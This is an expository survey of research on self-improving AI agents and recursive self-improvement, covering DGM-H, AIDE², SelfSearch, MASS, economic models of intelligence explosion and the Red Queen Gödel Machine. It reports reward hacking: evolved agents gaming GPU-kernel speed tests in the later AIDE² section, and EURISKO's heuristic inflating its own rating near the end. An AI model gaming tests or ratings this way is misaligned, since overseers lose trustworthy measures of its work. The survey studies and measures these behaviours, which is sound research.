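The researchers had excluded one task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, from all the earlier runs. In this task, the agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of grades that match an expert's. From each of the five runs on paper review and robotics, the researchers took the agent whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to improvements that came many edits later. They then moved the whole agent, or only one of its parts, to the mathematics grading task.

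| What they moved | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Only the evolved task agent | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Only the evolved improver | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved improver. The agents scored 0.0 on mathematics before the improver started work, so the gain didn't come from grading skill they already had. Improvers from the DGM that people had adapted to paper review and robotics also scored 0.0, so those adaptations didn't carry over to mathematics as DGM-H's did.

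The evolved improvers had learned to keep records, which is useful in any subject. They had written code to track scores across rounds and to store conclusions and plans. In one entry, an improver wrote that one version of the agent was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that another was better balanced but less accurate, and that the next edit should combine them.

But the comparison between 0.630 and 0.0 exaggerates how much the improver had learned, because the initial agent's answers in mathematics were unreadable too. The language model already has some ability to grade, so the score can jump once an improver fixes the format. The intervals suggest such jumps. When the researchers moved only the task agent, the median was 0.100, but at least one of the five runs must have reached about 0.56. The experiment gives good evidence that the evolved improvers were better at finding and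 fixing whatever kept the score at zero, but weaker evidence that they could improve an agent that already worked.

In another experiment, the researchers started with an agent that already worked, a human-built grader called ProofAutoGrader. They combined it with an evolved improver and ran DGM-H for 200 rounds. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. We would also need to know how far the initial improver could get from the same grader to tell how much the evolved improver's earlier experience contributed.

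The advantage looked smaller still in a longer run where the improvers could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, DGM-H reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved agents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, and the difference wasn't significant. With only five runs of each, the test can detect a difference only if all five comparisons favour the same side, so it may have missed a real advantage. The evolved agents also had more rounds in total, because they had already had 100 on other subjects.

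*Hyperagents* argues that small gains matter more at this level because further progress is harder. That is reasonable, but the same difficulty helps explain why a run that starts from scratch can catch up. The clearest benefit of transfer was faster early progress, which is valuable when every round costs money. The paper doesn't claim to have shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Transferring a forecast of what an edit will do

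An improver has to guess which edits will help, and testing a bad guess is expensive. Xie and colleagues added a forecaster to DGM-H. Before anyone tests an edit, the forecaster reads the proposed change and predicts the result on each task. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted overall score, $b$ the forecaster's usual overestimate and $y$ the parent's score, the improver gets one chance to revise the edit when

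$$\hat{y} - b < y.$$

For example, suppose the forecast is 0.52, the usual overestimate is 0.05 and the parent scored 0.50. The corrected forecast is 0.47, below the parent's score, so the improver revises the edit. The improver can also check which tasks are predicted to fail, and whether each predicted failure is a wrong answer or no answer.

The forecaster is a program that the improver can edit. Every five rounds, the improver uses its record of past mistakes to propose a new version, which takes over only if it predicts the next five results more accurately. In programming, the proposed versions did better in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, 19 or more wins would happen by chance about 4% of the time. On held-out programming problems, agents from the runs with a forecaster improved by 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary DGM-H.

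Xie and colleagues then moved a forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics to mathematics grading, with the rest of the system in its initial state. After 40 rounds, median accuracy on 100 held-out tasks was 4 points higher than with a fresh forecaster and 8 points higher than with none. This is a fairer test of transfer than the comparison between 0.630 and 0.0, because the systems with a fresh forecaster or none could also learn during the run.

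The gain is small, however, and all five runs used the same evolved forecaster. The runs show how much results in mathematics vary by chance, but not whether another forecaster trained the same way would have transferred as well. The forecaster also used extra computing. When Xie and colleagues gave every system the same number of tokens, the evolved forecaster's lead over a fresh one, measured by the best score so far averaged over the run, fell from 3.4% to 2.3%.

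### AIDE² and its two loops

DGM-H edits itself, whereas AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has one agent rewrite another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a score it can see. It has a fixed budget, which includes the cost of running its programs, to find better code. It then chooses one solution for each task, and a separate program scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is the average of these scores across all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces the previous best.

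A research agent can't get a better grade by spending more, because its budget is fixed. It also can't tune its solutions to the scores that determine whether it is kept, because those are private. Keeping them private made a practical difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites did better than the current best on the visible scores but worse on the private ones.

The tasks came from three families: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style puzzles and designing harnesses. The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an older Weco agent. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, did the rewriting in the outer loop.

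Srikanth and colleagues describe the process as recursive self-improvement, but during the main run the outer agent didn't change and the evolved agents never rewrote their successors. That run therefore shows a fixed improver producing better solvers, and a separate experiment was needed to test whether the solvers had also become better improvers.

The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 agents, counting the first. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. It can evidently find improvements in more than one run, but the number varied considerably.

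### What the rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it could spend its whole budget refining one idea. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting the code aggressively. It usually chooses between them by a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the strategy with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

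Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the strategy's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. After 50 tries, a strategy that the agent has tried four times gets a bonus of 1.40, compared with 0.51 for one it has tried 30 times, so the agent returns to strategies it has neglected. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also continues its best solution under a different strategy, which keeps the progress already made.

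AIDE₀ puts the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. The summary made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. If at least 15% of recent attempts have crashed, AIDE₈₅ also adds up to three common error messages to the prompt.

These changes address difficulties that arise in almost any long search, which may be why they transferred. Some of the benefit came from fixing weaknesses in the simplified starting agent, AIDE₀. On one outside benchmark, for example, five of its runs stopped early because the prompts had become too long for the language model.

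Some of the evolved code does nothing useful. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside tests. Another change repaired one task's scoring program, which had been failing every test case whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent any better at research. The improvement from 0.703 to 0.778 is therefore less informative than results on tasks that played no part in the run.

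### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that hadn't influenced which rewrites the loop accepted. AIDE₄₇ was the best agent after the first 50 steps. The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Agent | ALE-Bench: contest puzzles | MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions | FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting |
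|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence of transfer. AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-built agent is large on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀, but the two are within about one standard error of each other on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The last two accepted rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, since AIDE₄₇ had already done about as well as AIDE₈₅ on the other three.

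Weather forecasting was the least familiar subject. The agents had to improve the core code of a physics-based weather model, and nothing in the selection tasks resembled it. Both evolved agents found the same kind of numerical improvement in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and the human-built agent each found something comparable at most once. But this was only one task, and the agents were still editing code, running it and trying to raise a number. An evolved agent can apparently apply its search habits to a new science, but this test can't show whether they would help with work that has no automatic score.

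The new harness also helped other language models. With a larger budget, AIDE₈₅ running the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, compared with 1796 for AIDE₀ running the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Claude Fable 5 the two harnesses' scores were within one standard error of each other.

A higher score could also mean that the evolved agents had become better at exploiting weak tests. Srikanth and colleagues checked this by having agents speed up kernels for graphics processors. They compared each kernel's speed-up in an isolated test with its speed-up in real training code, and counted it as reward hacking if less than half of the gain survived or the kernel crashed. AIDE₀ reward-hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), AIDE₈₅ in 12 (32%) and the human-built agent in 15 (39%). The three-case gap between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built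 agent could easily be luck. Private scoring may have helped lower the rate from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ by favouring agents whose solutions worked on more than the tests they could see.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test compared two improvers on equal terms. They ran the outer loop again, starting from AIDE₄₇ as the research agent to improve. AIDE₄₇ itself did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in three others. Each run had 50 steps.

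The average final grade was 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. AIDE₄₇ approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and don't claim that AIDE₄₇ learned faster or that either agent was the better improver.

Three runs of each kind can reveal only a large difference. Suppose luck alone typically moves a run's final grade by 0.01 in either direction. The two averages would then have to differ by about 0.023, nearly a third of the whole gain in the main run, to pass the usual test of significance. The researchers would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. Even if all three AIDE₄₇ runs had finished above the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

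The test does make it unlikely that AIDE₄₇ is a very bad improver. It could have been one, because the loop had selected it for solving research tasks cheaply with Gemini 3 Flash, not for rewriting agents. The test's three runs also suggest that an agent produced by 47 steps of automated search can rewrite agents about as well as one that took people two years to develop.

But the test doesn't show whether evolution made the agent better at improving agents, because AIDE₀ never did the rewriting. If AIDE₀ had done it and reached only 0.75, AIDE₄₇'s result would be evidence that the ability to improve agents had grown along with the ability to solve tasks. The imp@50 experiment does include a comparison with the starting agent. The selection tasks may also have had little room left for improvement, since the main run had already reached 0.778. If so, a good improver and an average one would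 finish at nearly the same level.

### Improving without any tasks

AIDE² tests every new agent on many tasks, which uses more resources than any other step and ties the search to those tasks. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes the tasks. Its agent improves itself using only records of its earlier attempts to do so. If an edit failed because the agent misread a long file, for example, the next version can add a tool for viewing part of a file. The edited agent then makes the next round of edits. Two versions of the agent develop in parallel for ten rounds and can read each other's latest records. One looks for missing abilities, and the other looks for better ways to change course when a plan fails.

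The final agents did better on average than the initial one on all three benchmarks, with both GPT and DeepSeek models. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent's success rate rose from 43.8% to 55.1%. The DeepSeek search cost only $4.03. However, all three benchmarks involve software. The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Here, practice at editing an agent improved its coding, since editing an agent is a coding task. SelfSearch hasn't shown that the same practice would help with reviewing papers.

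Part of the experiment directly tested whether the improver needs to evolve. In one version, the initial agent made all the edits, but they still accumulated. The table gives the average success rate of the two final agents on 120 software problems.

| Version | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Evolving improver without past records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
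| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The evolving improver did better with both model families, but only by about two to four problems out of 120. Yang and colleagues call for further work on how consistently such gains appear across independent searches. An editable improver also helped in DGM-H, and by much more. But the DGM-H agents had to overcome unreadable answers, while the SelfSearch agent worked from the start, so an evolving improver may help less when the starting agent has no obvious fault.

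### Do agents reuse the skills they store?

Many agents save useful functions or instructions in a skill library for later tasks. This carries gains forward only if the agent needs those skills again, which it may never do. *Library Learning Doesn't*, a 2024 study, raises this doubt in its title.

SelfSearch provides some direct evidence, because Yang and colleagues counted how often the final agents used the tools they had built. Across 269 tasks, the agents with GPT used their tool for viewing a range of lines on 40.3% of tasks and their text-search tools on 8.6%. With DeepSeek, the figures were 33.8% and 23.6%. In one case, an agent repaired a function and then found the related tests and the code that called the function by using a text-search tool it had built for reading its own records.

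The GPT agents also built a reader for the records of their earlier attempts, but never used it on a benchmark task. During the search, one agent had used it to find and copy a tool that the other had made. A tool can therefore help an agent improve without helping it solve tasks. The usage counts also can't show how much any tool contributed to success, since an agent might have succeeded without it.

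Stored advice can even do harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, compared several ways for an agent to write notes for its future self while its language model stays fixed. Their method, RSEA, stores a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. It rewrites all three after each round, but updates its best version only if the new notes raise the score on separate validation tasks. If no notes help, it uses none.

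No type of notes worked best on all four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, RSEA raised the success rate from 64.6% to 69.3%. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updates its notes continually without checking them on separate tasks, reached 70.7%. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the same agent without notes. On the benchmarks that involved using software tools, a method that stored concrete workflows did best, by a small margin.

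The agent's notes make these differences easy to understand. One of RSEA's most useful household skills was to use the desk lamp before examining an object. On chores that involve examining something, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. On cleaning chores, where the advice was irrelevant, it fell by 6.5 points. Advice about desk lamps would be no use in an online shop, but the experiment doesn't test whether notes from one benchmark carry over to another, because the agent wrote new notes for each.

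Without the check on separate tasks, RSEA solved every task it had practised on, but its score was 33 points lower on the test. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reliability depends less on the type of notes than on the check used to decide which ones to keep. AIDE²'s private scores serve the same purpose. But the check guarantees only that the notes didn't hurt performance on the validation tasks. Some bad notes will pass by luck if there are few such tasks, and tasks from a new domain may differ from all of them.

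### Training the lessons into the model

Notes and tools help only when the agent uses them, whereas training can change what the model does by default. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, combine the two approaches in a method called MASS. A single language model solves tasks, evaluates the results and improves the way it works. Each cycle has two stages:

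1. The model writes a workflow for each task, which assigns roles to several copies of itself and specifies what each copy should report. It carries out the workflow, compares the result with the best so far, and revises the workflow.
2. The model carries out the best workflow several times and ranks the results. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the records of the best attempts, with the workflow removed from the prompt, so that it learns to organise its work this way without instructions.

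Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B on eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. An outside model judged the trained model's work against the original's on three held-out tasks from the same fields. The trained model's win rate rose from 53.9% to 69.9% over the two cycles.

The model was trained only on records of it solving tasks, yet it also became better at its other two roles. It found good workflows faster, and its accuracy as an evaluator rose from 73% to 93%. In *Hyperagents*, by contrast, an evolved task agent helped little when it was moved without its improver. The results may differ because MASS changes the weights of a model that fills every role, so anything the model learns from one role is available in the others. The tasks may also matter, because a good research workflow includes planning and checking, which are also useful for improving an agent.

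On four public research benchmarks, the trained model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output. This shows greater efficiency but not necessarily better answers, since a model that gets the same score with a quarter fewer tokens scores 1.33 times as much per token. The training and the benchmarks also all involve research done largely by writing code. A stronger test of transfer would use a subject where coding doesn't help, and compare how well the trained and original models improve the same starting agent.

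## When do gains compound, and when do they run out?

Self-rewriting agents can keep improving for dozens of rounds, but no experiment has yet clearly shown gains that grow from one round to the next. In *Hyperagents*, the main benefit of an evolved improver was faster early progress, and the ignition test on AIDE² was inconclusive. Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how much each gain helps produce the next and how much harder the next one is to find.

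### A model with one number

Suppose each round's gain is $\rho$ times the last. If the first gain is 10, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$10\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{n-1}).$$

| Rounds | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 65.1 | 100 | 159.4 |
| 50 | just under 20 | 99.5 | 500 | 11,639 |

With $\rho = 0.5$ the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total stays below 20 however long the loop runs. With $\rho = 1$ the total grows steadily, and with $\rho = 1.1$ its growth accelerates.

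You can't distinguish these cases from a short run. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only six points, although the 0.9 total will level off below 100 and the 1.1 total will grow without limit. The main AIDE² run accepted only seven rewrites, and its scores were noisy.

A system can improve itself and still have $\rho = 0$. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, which makes the programs it translates run faster. Given its own source code, it may produce a faster copy of itself. But the copy applies the same optimisations, so using it to compile the source again produces an identical program. If the first round cuts compiling time from ten minutes to six, it stays at six in every later round. To get a second gain, someone would have to add a new optimisation technique.

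### When research gets harder

In real research, both the effort and the difficulty change over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which in its usual form is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{-\beta} S^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, and $S$ is research effort. For AI, $A$ can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level of performance takes half as much computation. $\dot A$ is the speed at which $A$ rises, so the left side is the growth rate of $A$.

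The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly progress gets harder. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling $A$ halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

When people do the research, $S$ rises only if someone hires more of them. If AI does it, better AI may itself supply more effort. Suppose $S$ rises in proportion to $A$. The equation then becomes, in suitable units,

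$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda - \beta},$$

and the growth rate rises over time only if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 15%, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many would occur in less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, where capability goes to infinity in finite time. No real process can do that, so some limit outside the equation must eventually apply. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never reaches a ceiling.

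The two models set different thresholds for acceleration. A system that starts at 100 and gains 10, then 11, then 12.1 has $\rho = 1.1$, but it grows by the same 10% every round. In the second model, this is only the borderline case, $\lambda/\beta = 1$. Gains can therefore compound without the growth rate rising.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and separates two things that $\lambda$ combines. His reproduction number is

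$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of this that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how fast research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below. With $a = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, a laboratory that puts half of the potential gain to use has $\mathcal{R} = 0.75$. If it used four-fifths, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 1.2. Better testing and review could thus take a laboratory past the threshold with no change in the AI model.

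This ratio doesn't measure the ordinary speed of research. A company that doubles its spending may progress much faster while $\mathcal{R}$ stays below 1, so fast progress doesn't prove a self-amplifying loop exists.

### Computers, experiments and waiting

AI research needs ideas, but it also needs computers to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If AI doubles the supply of researchers but the number of computers stays the same, $S$ won't double. If researchers and computers contribute equally, with $S = \sqrt{\text{researchers} \times \text{computers}}$, $S$ rises by only 41%, and self-sustaining acceleration requires $\lambda/\beta$ to be above 2. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both researchers and computers, extra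 researchers add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the one attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computers, which was inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need larger computers. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress helped most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this, in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the level of algorithmic progress and $T$ is the computing used for training. Once $A$ passes $T$, further algorithmic progress adds no capability until $T$ increases.

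Waiting time also limits how fast gains compound. A better research model can't help build its successor until people have trained and tested it. Burtsev shows that however fast the research goes, a small gain can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}$ per development cycle. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 20% in six months.

Better AI models can loosen these limits by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but leave it out of their numerical estimate, partly because it works more slowly.

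### What the estimates say

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell in other fields too, including agriculture.

Gains can still compound when ideas get harder to find, because the threshold depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Over about 40 years, chips went through some 20 doublings while research effort went through only about four, which gives a ratio of roughly 5. If chips had been able to do all the work of designing and making better chips, progress could have accelerated even though each doubling was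 harder than the last. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about a third.

For software and AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies which find that past progress doesn't sustain itself unless AI ability feeds back into research. They then estimate how strong that feedback would have to be. Their condition, slightly simplified, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times k \times u > 1.$$

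Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $\lambda/\beta$ is about 1. The second term, $k$, is the number of points AI models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index when $\ln A$ rises by 1. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute. The third, $u$, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes with each extra point. The condition therefore holds if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

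If algorithms become three times as efficient, models gain about seven points. The next tripling will take the same time only if research effort also triples. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points multiply it by about 2.7, which is almost enough.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model made engineers no faster, and use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from a recent Claude model. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, seven points don't quite double the effort, and more people and computers have to supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration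 by itself.

The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. The estimates they list for algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that figure is right and research effort still triples, $\lambda/\beta$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If staff were only twice as productive, each point would be worth about 4%, below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may be adding more per point.

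Even a loop that sustained itself might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could improve quickly at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, but slowly at work that is hard to score.

It could also speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model has two stages, each taking 50 hours, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage twice as fast saves 25 hours. Making it a hundred times as fast saves 49.5, and further improvements to it can save at most another half-hour. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

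### Is AI research already twice as fast?

Companies that build AI have the best data on whether this is happening. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

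Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so such judgements depend partly on what staff think. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warns that well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind are hard to get. METR also criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

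In September Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The figure had been below 1% in February. Claude worked with full autonomy in none of the areas measured. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

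The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet the company didn't think its research had doubled in speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck.

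Outsiders can check only some of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who could see it.

### How a loop stalls

The simplest way for a loop to stall is to run out of candidates. The tuner with 60 combinations of settings has nothing left to try after 60 trials. Larger spaces have limits too. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

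Burtsev's model shows how such a limit can end a period of acceleration. Suppose that the most a line of research can achieve is 1, that progress so far is $x$, and that difficulty rises as $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$. If the realised gain $\chi a$ stays at 4, then

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{4(1-x)}{2} = 2(1-x).$$

The loop starts with $\mathcal{R} = 2$. $\mathcal{R}$ falls to 1 when half of the possible progress is complete, and the loop fades after that. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

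Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from 1976, is an early example of a loop that ran out of useful candidates. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. By making small changes to existing definitions, it reached the counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and proposed the well-known conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After that it found little of interest. Lenat thought this was because AM could create new concepts but not new heuristics, and the old ones suited number theory less well than set theory.

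His next program, EURISKO, could also change its heuristics. It designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had guided the search, and he gave the program about 40% of the credit. But EURISKO didn't keep improving either. One of its heuristics got a high rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics that had discovered other useful ones. The rating system couldn't distinguish this from real success.

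In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown also attributed AM's early success partly to a good match between its search space and its subject. AM's definitions were short programs in the language Lisp, which happens to express basic mathematics compactly, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. As the definitions grew longer, the match got worse and such changes mostly produced nonsense. Other researchers objected that Lenat's published account didn't fully agree with AM's code, so it remains unclear how much AM discovered without his help.

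A loop also stalls when its evaluator can't distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Once several agents pass every test, their scores are identical, even if one would do much better on harder problems. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* quotes the researcher Alex Iacob as saying that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". That slightly overstates the limit, because agents have often improved on tasks that weren't used to select them, but once the test stops separating candidates, further improvement depends on luck.

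Noise in the test scores causes a less obvious kind of stall. Suppose that an agent solves 80% of tasks, and that 20 different edits leave its ability unchanged. If each edited agent attempts 100 fresh tasks, the luckiest will typically score about 87%. A loop that keeps the highest score will accept that edit and record a false gain of seven points. A later edit that really raises the agent's ability to 83% will beat the recorded score only about one time in nine, so the loop will usually reject it. Testing on more tasks helps, but every round then takes more compute.

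### Letting the evaluator improve

If a fixed evaluator limits a loop's progress, one remedy is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, named after the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like DGM-H, the system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, but its archive also contains evaluators, such as programs that review code or grade proofs.

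An agent would have an easy life if it could choose a lenient judge. The system therefore works in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, other evaluators evolve and take a test of their own, on examples with known answers or human judgements.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over if it does better than the old one on that test.
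4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares scores from different judges.

Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen search with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. In programming, both searches used real tests, and the Red Queen search added an evolving code reviewer. On held-out problems from DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, its best agent solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the fixed search's best agent. Both used GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning effort. A standard harness with the same model and effort solved 68.8%. At equal cost, the two searches did about equally well until the fixed one stopped improving. The Red Queen search kept improving, as one would expect if a better evaluator postpones a stall. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, its lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%.

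For the robot from *Hyperagents*, the researchers changed the task instead of the evaluator, starting with walking and then putting increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. On the held-out task, jumping, agents from these searches scored 0.365 on average, compared with 0.306 for agents from searches that used only ordinary walking. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without them. If obstacles made no difference, both failures would still fall in the group without obstacles about 22% of the time. The result is consistent with the theory that varied training tasks help transfer, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

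Scientific papers have no automatic score, so the evaluator matters most in this task. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the Red Queen search and 21.8% of those from the fixed search, at similar cost. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search, but the gap remains without it, at 42.0% against 25.7%. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the Red Queen papers and another accepting 81%. No human reviewers read the papers, so the experiment shows only that the agents got better at satisfying AI judges, including some they hadn't trained against.

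On olympiad proofs, the Red Queen agent and the fixed search's agent both averaged 3.73 out of 7 at matched cost. A longer Red Queen search raised its agent's score to 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. That lead depended on the Red Queen search's own grader. Without that grader on the panel, the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

The evaluators improved more clearly. The evolved proof grader agreed with human grades better than the alternatives did, and its search cost a third as much as the next-best one's. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the Red Queen search collected AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer it was replacing, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it agreed with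 the real decisions on human-written papers less often than the fixed-search reviewer did.

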